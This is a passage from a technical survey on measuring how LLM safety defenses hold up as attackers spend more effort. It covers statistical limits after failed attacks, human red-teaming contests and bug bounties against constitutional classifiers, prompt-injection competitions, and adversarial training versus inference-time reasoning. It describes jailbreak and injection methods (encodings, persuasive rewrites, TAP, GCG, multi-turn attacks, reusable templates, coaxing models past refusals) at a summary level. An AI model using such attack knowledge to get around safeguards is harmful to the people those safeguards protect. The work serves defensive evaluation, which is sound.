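| Plain request, repeated | 7 | 5 |
| Request with random character changes | 3 | 16 |
| Encoded request, repeated | 67 | 13 |
| Encoded request, reworded each time | 74 | 57 |

The self-check looked very strong against random character changes, but the encoded request broke it 67 times with the same budget. Only 24 of those 67 breaks produced an answer with operationally useful detail. Rewording the encoded request made no clear difference, as the rise from 67 to 74 is within the margin of error. Rewording did matter against the filter. A filter of this kind always gives the same verdict for the same text, so 100 copies of an encoded request test it only once.

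Swapping the attacker model to test whether it is too weak can give opposite results on different sets of requests. When He and colleagues ran their version of Rainbow Teaming against gpt-oss-120b, replacing a Qwen attacker model with a Mistral one raised the success rate from 0% to 22% on HarmBench but lowered it from 47% to 26% on JailbreakBench. The zero on HarmBench therefore probably came from how the attack, the attacker model and those particular requests interacted, not from a general weakness of the Qwen model. An evaluator should try more than one attacker model and more than one set of requests before attributing a low success rate to the attacker model.

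Tests often end before a rare success occurs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures in every model it tested by sending the same prompts repeatedly, and concluded that tests with one response per prompt underestimate the risk. In the prompt-injection contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), teams that eventually succeeded first made an average of 89 unsuccessful submissions when a text classifier guarded the system, and 506 when a language model did. The numbers varied widely between teams, so a typical team may have needed far fewer than the average. Still, a test of 50 submissions could have produced a flat curve at zero for some attackers who later succeeded.

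The section on judging described how to look for missed successes by reading a random sample of unflagged responses. For a plateau, the sample should come from the requests that remain unbroken.

An evaluator can test whether requests resist many attacks or only one by trying other attacks on them and counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends this for image classifiers and calls it attack bundling. If 100 attacks each break a different 1% of the examples, every individual curve is flat at 1%, yet together the attacks break every example. The combined attack's budget is the sum of the separate budgets, and false alarms also add up across attacks.

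### The limit after zero successes

Sometimes a curve is flat at zero. Suppose an attack makes $n$ independent attempts on one request, each with the same probability of success $p$, and all of them fail. The chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which so many failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

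After 200 failures, the true probability of success could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 1.5% per attempt. At 1.5%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

Substituting the limit into the formula for repeated attempts gives the highest plausible chance of success for an attacker who makes $N$ attempts:

$$1-(1-p)^N=1-0.05^{N/n}.$$

| Attacker's attempts | Limit after 200 failures | Limit after 20,000 failures |
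|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 14% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 78% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 14% |

When $N=n$, the limit is 95%, so a test with no successes gives almost no assurance about an attacker who makes as many attempts as the test did. To bring the limit on the attacker's chance of success below 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, that is roughly 58,000 failures on one request.

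The limit also depends on how the evaluator spreads the attempts over requests. Suppose that 100 attempts at each of 100 requests all fail. These 10,000 failures limit the average per-attempt probability of success on those requests to about 0.03%. But even if the evaluator chose the requests at random, 3% of similar requests could break at the first attempt, because a sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of missing them all.

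Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same reasoning to calculate how large a safety benchmark must be. Ruling out a 1% rate of harmful responses takes 299 prompts with no harmful response. Kaur also asks how far such a clean result should shift an evaluator's belief between two possible rates. If the evaluator starts out thinking that 1% and 0.5% are equally likely, 520 prompts with no harmful response lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 43%. A benchmark of a few hundred prompts can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

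The calculation also applies to whole attack campaigns. If a campaign succeeds with probability $q_1$ against a weak model and $q_0$ against a strong one, $n$ independent failed campaigns multiply the odds that the model is weak by

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

In one of Kaur's examples, an attack breaks weak models 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, so one failure divides the odds that a model is weak by nine. An attack that breaks weak models 90% of the time and strong ones 85% of the time must fail more than five times to provide the same evidence, even though it succeeds just as often against weak models. This is another reason to test an attack on models known to be weak.

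### Dependent attempts and fixed lists

The $n$ in these formulas is the number of independent attempts, which can be much smaller than the number of messages sent. If an evaluator sends each of 10 prompts 20 times and the system always responds to a given prompt in the same way, the 200 messages count as only 10 independent attempts, and the limit is 26% rather than 1.5%.

Counting distinct prompts can still overstate $n$, because a new prompt is a new test only if it changes something the defense responds to. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, paraphrases and random character changes produced the same number of distinct prompts per request, but the paraphrases got past one filter on 26 fewer requests than the character changes did, and past another filter on 33 more.

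A fixed list of attacks isn't a random sample of what an attacker might write. When 200 published templates all fail, the $3/n$ limit would extend to new templates only if attackers drew them at random from the same source. In practice, developers may have trained the model on the published templates, and attackers will look for something different.

When a search learns from its failures, the independent unit is the run. If 10 separate runs of 20 attempts all fail, they count as 10 failures, and the limit of 26% applies to the chance that another run of 20 attempts succeeds. The limit does not apply to a run of 200 attempts, which might improve after a slow start.

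### Two plateaus in a frontier-model study

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports one flat curve for static attacks and another for adaptive ones. It is a later version of the red-team study whose per-attempt success rate the first section mentioned. The original version, from June 2026, covered Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the revision added Fable 5.1. The attacks used 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of five judge models reviewed each response that an automatic scorer flagged, and at least four had to agree that it was harmful.

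| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed transformations of the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| TAP, up to three steps | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The fixed transformations, which include encodings and role-play, succeeded 80 times in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 17 times in the same number of attempts on Fable 5. Franco considers this strong evidence that obfuscation alone no longer works against frontier models. The large total gives a precise average for these six transformations, but each request was tried only six times, once with each transformation. The results don't show how often new encodings would succeed, or the same ones with the request reworded each time.

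Flat curves are still evidence that these models resist a familiar kind of attack, because similar attacks work on weaker models. In He and colleagues' tests, a set of five encodings succeeded on between 76.5% and 96% of HarmBench requests on five other models. The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because He and colleagues used a single safety classifier as their judge, and *Depth, Not Breadth* warns that such classifiers can flag an encoded exchange that contains no harmful help.

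Missed successes are unlikely to explain the low rates unless the scorer failed on a whole type of answer. The panel saw only flagged responses, so it couldn't recover anything the scorer missed. But even if the scorer had caught one success in ten, the true rate on Opus 4.8 would be only 1.7%. It would be more serious if the scorer couldn't read encoded answers, because it might then miss nearly all of them.

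Just over half of the successes that Franco counts by step for TAP, the adaptive attack, came at the first step (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1). These totals differ somewhat from the numbers the panel confirmed. Franco concludes that further steps gain the attacker little. However, the search stopped after three steps, and some decline in new successes is normal in any attack because the easiest requests succeed first.

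Three steps are too few to tell a curve that is leveling off from one that is rising slowly. On Fable 5.1, the first step succeeded on about 4.7% of requests, and the total after three steps was 8.6%. If each step had half as many successes as the one before, the total would be 8.1% after three steps and never exceed 9.3%. If the second step had half as many successes as the first, the third a third as many, and so on, the total would be 8.5% after three steps but 24% after 100. The second pattern fits slightly better, but three points can't support a forecast either way. In He and colleagues' tests on other models, TAP's success rate was still rising well beyond its first 10 calls.

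These results also show a version of the first warning sign from image classifiers. On Fable 5.1, the single persuasive rewrite succeeded on 15.7% of the requests about criminal and economic harm, while TAP succeeded on 11.3%. An attack with no feedback therefore succeeded on some requests where the search failed, so the search can't have reached the model's limit on those requests. The attacker models may also have limited the search. They were open-weight Qwen models with 32 and 27 billion parameters, and stronger attackers generally succeed more often.

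Part of Fable 5's low rate comes from empty replies. It returned nothing in 44% of the persuasion and TAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded about equally often on the two models (9.7% and 10.1%). Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage under search comes mostly from declining to engage. However, the requests that got replies may have been easier ones, and an empty reply still protects against that attempt. Empty replies also give the search nothing to learn from, so the requests that produced them might fail under any attack or might only need a different approach. Repeated sampling on those requests would help distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on feedback.

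## Human red-teaming: success against people, turns and hours

In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses, usually at the invitation of its developer. When they work by hand, the budget axis may show hours, attempts or turns, which are the messages one person sends in a conversation. These units are less uniform than model calls because people learn from their failures, share discoveries and differ widely in skill. They also choose which targets to spend time on, and they stop when they have earned the reward, run out of ideas or get bored. A defense can therefore face very different amounts of pressure in the same number of hours.

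### Time to first success

A time-to-first-success curve shows the share of testers who have found a jailbreak by each point in time. If a tester gives up after 20 hours without finding one, the evaluator knows only that this person would have needed more than 20 hours, which statisticians call a censored observation. Leaving such testers out makes the defense look weaker than it is, and so does recording 20 hours as their time to success.

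The Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medical trials, counts each person for as long as they keep trying. If $n_j$ testers are still at work just before time $t_j$, and $d_j$ of them succeed at that time, the estimated share who have not succeeded by time $t$ is

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

Suppose one of five testers succeeds after 10 hours, one gives up after 20, one succeeds after 40, and the last two stop after 50 without success. At 10 hours, one of five succeeds, which leaves 80% without a success. At 40 hours, one of the three still trying succeeds, which leaves two-thirds of that 80%, or 53%. The estimated success rate at 40 hours is therefore 47%. Simply counting successes gives 40%, but this means assuming that the tester who gave up at 20 hours would still have failed at 40.

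The method assumes that testers who stop would have been as likely to succeed, had they kept going, as those who continue, which is doubtful in red-teaming. The curve will overstate how fast testers succeed if the people who give up are the ones making no progress, and understate it if the best testers leave for better-paid work.

### Conversations with a 30-minute limit

The same analysis works for requests instead of testers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defenses, all built on a small Llama 3 model, against experienced red-teamers using an ordinary chat window. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request. A second or third person sometimes started the same request afresh, for instance when the first succeeded only partly.

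People succeeded on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests against a defense called CYGNET, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. Against the other three defenses, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. CYGNET had withstood automated attacks better than a related defense called RR, yet people broke CYGNET more often. A ranking of defenses based on automated attacks can therefore be wrong for human attackers.

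These defenses are now old. The automated attacks used a single turn, while about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one, so the results don't show how much of the humans' advantage came from skill and how much from longer conversations.

Li and colleagues also report the average time per successful attack, which ranged from 12.6 to 17.3 minutes and had no consistent relation to the success rate. The time limit may explain this. If the chance of success per minute is constant, and people break a defense on 70% of requests within 30 minutes, their successful attacks will take about 12 minutes on average. If they break it on only 20%, the average will be about 14 minutes. Without a limit, the averages over all requests would be about 25 minutes and 2 hours 15 minutes, so averaging only the successes within the limit hides nearly all of the difference.

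In a separate test, the red-teamers tried to recover biological knowledge that developers had attempted to remove from a model. Thirty minutes was too short, so Li and colleagues lifted the limit and ended the test after 240 hours in total. The red-teamers still succeeded less often than on any of the HarmBench defenses. Li and colleagues suggest that they lacked the necessary subject knowledge, which more time may not make up for.

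### Public competitions

The company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI models for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to violate their rules in 44 scenarios. About 62,000 attempts, or one in 29, succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly on every type of violation the organizers asked for.

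The paper also plots violations against the number of queries, and this curve rises much faster. With one query per scenario, the agents violated their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 queries, most came close to 100%. For these queries, the researchers replayed attacks from a set of 4,700 that they had selected from the contest's successes. The curve therefore measures how many queries it takes to succeed with reused attacks, and leaves out the month of work that went into finding them. Reuse is still a serious threat, since the attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

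*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

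Dziemian and colleagues plotted total successful attacks against attempts and got roughly straight lines. Unlike an attack budget curve, this plot counts further successes on scenarios that participants had already broken. After about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, participants had broken 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), despite a success rate of 0.5% per attempt. The human competition that Nasr and colleagues held showed the same contrast. The straight lines don't rule out learning, since participants may have moved on to harder scenarios as they improved.

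Some of the lines bend upward where participants discovered a reusable attack. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks, and in four of them a single person had written every attack. A few skilled people therefore had a large effect on the totals. An attempt after such a discovery is also much more likely to succeed than one before it.

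### Two generations of constitutional classifiers

Some of the longest human tests were of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that screen conversations with a model and are trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. They invited 405 people, of whom 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. To qualify, a single method had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

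None of the 113 reports met this standard, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues excluded this report because the classifier itself had worked, so their result applies to the classifier and not to the whole system they had set up.

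Sharma and colleagues estimated the number of hours by counting the time slots in which each person used the system and adjusting the total with a survey of participants. Their estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that it may be too high because it relies on self-reported hours. The figure usually quoted, "over 3,000 hours", is below the interval.

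The curve also depends on how success is defined. Nine reports contained sufficiently detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions. Over 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and four contained one to the hardest, so a curve of time to the first answer would look very different from one of time to all ten. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that a partial jailbreak would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that non-experts need reliable help with nearly every step of a complex process. Their argument is persuasive when applied to a novice attempting the whole process, but someone who is missing only one step may need only one answer.

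Rewards influenced what the participants looked for. According to Sharma and colleagues, participants with the most successful reports mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to include the expected details. Participants also earned the full amount for an answer once it had half as much detail as an unprotected model's answer, so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack.

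In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version, which refused far fewer harmless requests, to the public for a week. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker without expert knowledge would struggle to judge.

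*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor and compares four systems. It defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as a single attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In the table, a universal jailbreak gets answers to all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
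|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the final system, with rewards of up to $35,000. It had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, with one found in 198,000 queries, but a single discovery is weak evidence for a ranking. If discoveries occur independently at a constant rate per query, a system as weak as the second or third would show at most one vulnerability in that many queries almost half the time. A system as weak as the previous generation would do so about 12% of the time.

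Cunningham and colleagues also note that the one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest discovery on any other system. This comparison favors systems with few discoveries, because the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single discovery time.

### What 3,000 hours without a success can prove

Suppose that testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, so that the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. As with the $3/n$ rule for failed attempts, the 95% upper limit on $\lambda$ is about $3/T$. For 3,000 hours, the limit is one discovery per 1,000 hours, and an attacker with 100 hours would have at most about a 10% chance of success. At that rate, we would expect three or four discoveries in the 3,700 hours of the public challenge, so the one that occurred doesn't contradict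 the first program's result, even if we ignore the differences between the two systems. For the successor's 1,736 hours, the limit is about one per 580 hours. The later test is weaker evidence against universal jailbreaks than the earlier one, although it covers a more practical system.

The rate changes over time because people learn and change direction. In *Agent Red-Teaming*, Croft presents an account by one of the leading contestants in Gray Swan's 2025 competition, who spent several hours rewording an approach that had worked on every other model, then started again with a different idea and succeeded in 10 minutes. Success also came late in the public challenge, where all four successes fell on the last two of seven days. If they had fallen independently and at random over seven equally busy days, this would happen only 0.7% of the time. Some delay was to be expected, though, because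 participants had to work through eight questions and Anthropic didn't announce cash prizes until the third day.

Differences in skill can make a group's success rate fall over time even if each tester's rate stays constant. The best testers tend to succeed early, so the remaining hours come mostly from weaker ones.

For these reasons, hours from different people don't simply add up. Let $h_k(u)$ be tester $k$'s rate of discovery after $u$ hours of work. If the testers work independently and tester $k$ stops after $T_k$ hours, the chance that nobody succeeds is

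$$\exp\left(-\sum_k\int_0^{T_k}h_k(u)\,du\right).$$

This depends only on total hours if everyone has the same constant rate. Suppose instead that a jailbreak takes 100 hours of connected work by one person, as the universal jailbreak of the second system in the table did. A hundred people who each stop after 30 hours will contribute 3,000 hours and never find it, while one person who works for 100 hours will. Active participants in Sharma and colleagues' program spent an average of about 26 hours each. Universal jailbreaks of the previous-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues tested took an average of 27 hours to find.

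If skill matters most, the independent unit is the person. No successes among 183 people gives an upper limit of about 1.6% on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort. The public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak among 339 people, which is well within this limit. But neither figure applies to a more skilled group. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside their bounty program, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table. The bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries.

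Testers also duplicate each other's work. If 100 people each spend their first 10 hours on the same published techniques, they add 1,000 hours to the total but may explore little more than one person would in 10 hours. Sharing results avoids this repetition, but then one discovery can lead to many successes that aren't independent. A list of each tester's hours, result and access to earlier findings would therefore be more informative than the total hours.

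### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. Finding one for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

The institute describes this as a 40-fold increase. It is good evidence that the second model required more work, but part of the difference comes from what attackers already knew. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new one. Each figure is also a single time. If times to success followed the exponential distribution that a constant rate implies, and both models were equally hard to break, one of two times would be at least $r$ times the other with probability

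$$\frac{2}{1+r}.$$

A 40-fold difference would then occur by chance about 5% of the time, and a tenfold difference 18% of the time. Real times may vary less, especially when the same team does the work.

The institute found large differences even among recent systems. On one model, finding a universal jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so a time for one subject can't represent the whole model. Jailbreaking open-weight models took about 20 minutes. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into defending their systems, and found little relation between a model's general ability and its robustness.

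During 2026, the institute continued to find universal jailbreaks within hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 states that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. These times are for cybersecurity jailbreaks, so they don't show whether defenses against biological misuse have improved since 2025.

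### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after internal and external red-teaming. Shortly afterward, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards by coordinating several AI agents. Pliny published screenshots and said the method had produced useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes the claim and the company's reply.

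Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. In its view, Pliny had only coaxed the model to continue after refusing, a known weakness of nearly all language models. The strongest protections against dangerous uses are separate classifiers, which still work when the model stops refusing. Anthropic also said that some of the published outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A wider review of recent use found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

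Pliny and Anthropic disagree partly about what counts as success. If getting past the model's own refusals is enough, Pliny's claim is plausible. The automated attacks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* also got harmful answers from Fable 5 on some requests. But Anthropic's standard requires meaningful help with high-risk activities despite the classifiers, and general information in a few screenshots wouldn't meet it. However, Anthropic is assessing its own product when it describes the outputs.

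In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute explains why a model can look very robust in its developer's safety report while people quickly post harmful outputs from it. Companies defend a narrow set of dangerous subjects much more heavily than the rest, and the posted outputs are on other subjects. A bug bounty for universal jailbreaks on the protected subjects and a collection of screenshots on many subjects can both be accurate, because they measure different kinds of success. Screenshots can show that an attack succeeded, but they leave out the failed attempts and the hours of work that came before it.

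## When the defender spends more too

An attack budget curve describes a defense that stays the same while the attacker spends more. The developer can spend more too, for example on a larger model, adversarial training (training the model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them) or longer reasoning before each answer. A steep curve matters less if a cheap round of training would move it far to the right. An evaluator has to vary both budgets to find out which side is gaining.

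### A surface with two budgets

Let $S(A,D)$ be the attack success rate when the attacker spends $A$ and the defender spends $D$. This function is a surface over the two budgets, and an ordinary attack budget curve is a slice through it at one value of $D$. A contour joins points with the same success rate, as a contour on a map joins points of the same height. It gives the attack budget $A_s(D)$ needed to reach success rate $s$ against a defense that cost $D$. On log-log axes, its slope is

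$$e=\frac{d\ln A_s}{d\ln D}.$$

If $e$ is constant, doubling the defense budget multiplies the budget an attacker needs for the same success rate by $2^e$. When both sides double their budgets, the attacker's success rate stays the same if $e=1$, rises if $e$ is below 1, and falls if $e$ is above 1.

A defense can drive the success rate toward zero at every fixed attack budget, yet the success rate can still rise if the attacker matches the defender's spending. Suppose $S=A/(A+\sqrt{D})$, which gives $e=0.5$. With $A$ fixed at 100, success falls from 50% at $D$ = 10,000 to 1% at $D$ = 100 million. But if both sides spend 10,000, the success rate is 99%, and it keeps rising as they increase their budgets equally.

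### Adversarial training against stronger attacks

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, measured contours for adversarial training on Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. In most tests, they turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, rating film reviews and comparing passwords. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct classification into a wrong one, so there was little room for error in judging success. The attacks added random tokens, text optimized with GCG, or text that BEAST built one token at a time without gradients.

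Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

More attack computation raised the success rate smoothly. Howe and colleagues fitted straight lines to the log odds of success, which means that for attack computation $\kappa$ and success rate $\rho$,

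$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=c\,\kappa^{a}.$$

If $a=1$, ten times as much computation raises a 1% success rate to about 9%. Larger models often had a smaller $a$, so extra computation helped the attacker less, but for some combinations of task and attack, larger models had a larger $a$.

In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 new examples, added the results to a pool and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models reached the same robustness as small ones in fewer rounds but needed more computation to do so.

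Howe and colleagues then plotted the attack computation needed for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training. On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every Pythia model, so the attacker gained whenever both sides doubled their computation. The defender did even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attacker inserted the attack text near the end of the prompt instead of at the very end, but no model reliably withstood text placed at the beginning.

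Attacks can require a lot of computation even when the slope is below 1. On the spam task, adversarial training that used 0.001% as much computation as the model's pretraining (its initial training on general text) cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. That attack used about a tenth as much computation on a single email as the entire adversarial training. At that strength, an attacker working through many emails would use more computation per success than the defender had used in total. The slope measures how this balance changes as both budgets grow.

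### The extrapolation to larger models

Howe and colleagues also suggest that defenders could have the advantage in the long run. The slopes below 1 are consistent with this because they describe what happens when the model's size stays fixed. As model size increased, the contours moved up and to the left, so an attack on a larger model required more computation for a given amount of defense. A defender who keeps moving to larger models could therefore gain an advantage even though each model's contour favors the attacker.

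Suppose the compute an attacker needs is proportional to $N^{g}D^{e}$, where $N$ is the model's size. If the defender increases $N$ and $D$ together, the combined exponent is $e+g$. With $e=0.5$ and $g=0.7$, doubling both multiplies the attacker's compute by 2.3. The long-run claim depends on size continuing to help well beyond the 11.6 billion parameters of the largest Pythia model, which nobody has tested. The defense budget on the graph also leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, though developers may not count that as defense because they build larger models for other reasons. The benefit of size also depends on the attack. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, it was much smaller against templates that take little compute than against gradient-based attacks such as GCG.

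Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed the public Pythia data and found that the computation needed to push attack success below 10% grows with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training, while its pretraining takes ten times as much computation. This favors a defender facing an attack of fixed strength, but the analysis doesn't cover an attacker whose budget also grows. Canale also proved that if the computation needed for defense is a sum of several power laws, an exponent fitted to small models is too low for large ones, because the fastest-growing term may be negligible in small models.

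### More reasoning at run time

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a defense that requires no training against the attacks. They had two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, spend different amounts of computation on reasoning before answering. In most tests, they also varied the attacker's budget, so the results form a surface over both budgets and not just a curve. The attacker's budget was, for example, the length of a many-shot prompt, the number of attempts by an automated attacker or the number of optimization steps.

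The clearest results came from arithmetic problems in which the attacker controlled a part of the prompt that the model was told to ignore, and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. With many-shot prompts, the attacker's success rate approached zero at every attack budget as the model did more reasoning. In a web-browsing task with hidden instructions, it also fell to zero in most settings. Given the earlier formula, these results don't establish that defenders would win if attackers increased their budgets at the same rate as defenders.

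More reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. An automated attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the requests, because the attacker often removed the signs of harmful intent and asked for information with legitimate uses. The judge compared the answer with the original harmful request, although the model's policy may have allowed an answer to the reworded one. More reasoning can't prevent an answer that the policy permits, even if that answer is just as useful to the attacker.

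Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

| Reasoning level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

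The highest level roughly doubled the number of attempts. With only 20 successes per level, each average has a standard error of about 22% if attempts are independent, so the differences among the middle three levels mean little. The levels are settings rather than amounts of computation, so no slope can be calculated from the table.

Attackers can partly influence a model's reasoning at run time, unlike its adversarial training. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that made o1-mini easier to break by making it reason less. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

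### Does more reasoning really help?

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, with limits of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. For one model, QwQ-32B, raising the limit 160-fold increased the share of injected instructions it correctly ignored from about 35% to 75%. More reasoning brought no clear gain on harmful requests, which agrees with Zaremba and colleagues' results. The attacks came from fixed test sets, so the study doesn't show how much extra effort would have restored the attacker's success.

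Wu and colleagues also point out that the earlier study assumed attackers could see only the final answer. When they searched the reasoning for signs that the model had followed the injected instructions, one model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. They acknowledge that this matters little if an injection never affects the final answer, but visible reasoning can reveal a secret or harmful instructions. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the problem if the model can use tools while reasoning. In a simulation of such a system, another model's robustness fell from 100% to about 87%.

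In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue that run-time computation helps mainly when training has already prepared the model for the kind of input it faces. They note that on images altered to fool chatbots, maximum reasoning reduced the attack success rate against an OpenAI vision model only from 46% to 39%. In their own tests, they used a gradient-based attack to alter images so that three vision models would give a chosen wrong answer. They defended the models by instructing them to trust an accompanying text over the image, and increased run-time computation by repeating that text. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed.

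| Adversarial training | No instruction | Text given once | Text repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

Extensive adversarial training made the attack take about four times as many steps without the instruction, and more than eight times as many with the instruction repeated five times. The two defenses therefore reinforce each other, and how a defender divides computation between them matters more than the total. Most of the gain came from adding the instruction in the first place. The further rise from 50.8 to 63.2 is about the size of the statistical uncertainty, so these results are weak evidence that more run-time computation keeps helping.

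Other studies found that reasoning did not help, or even made models easier to attack. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports that its jailbreaks worked about equally well on OpenAI's gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers can exploit very long reasoning to weaken refusals.

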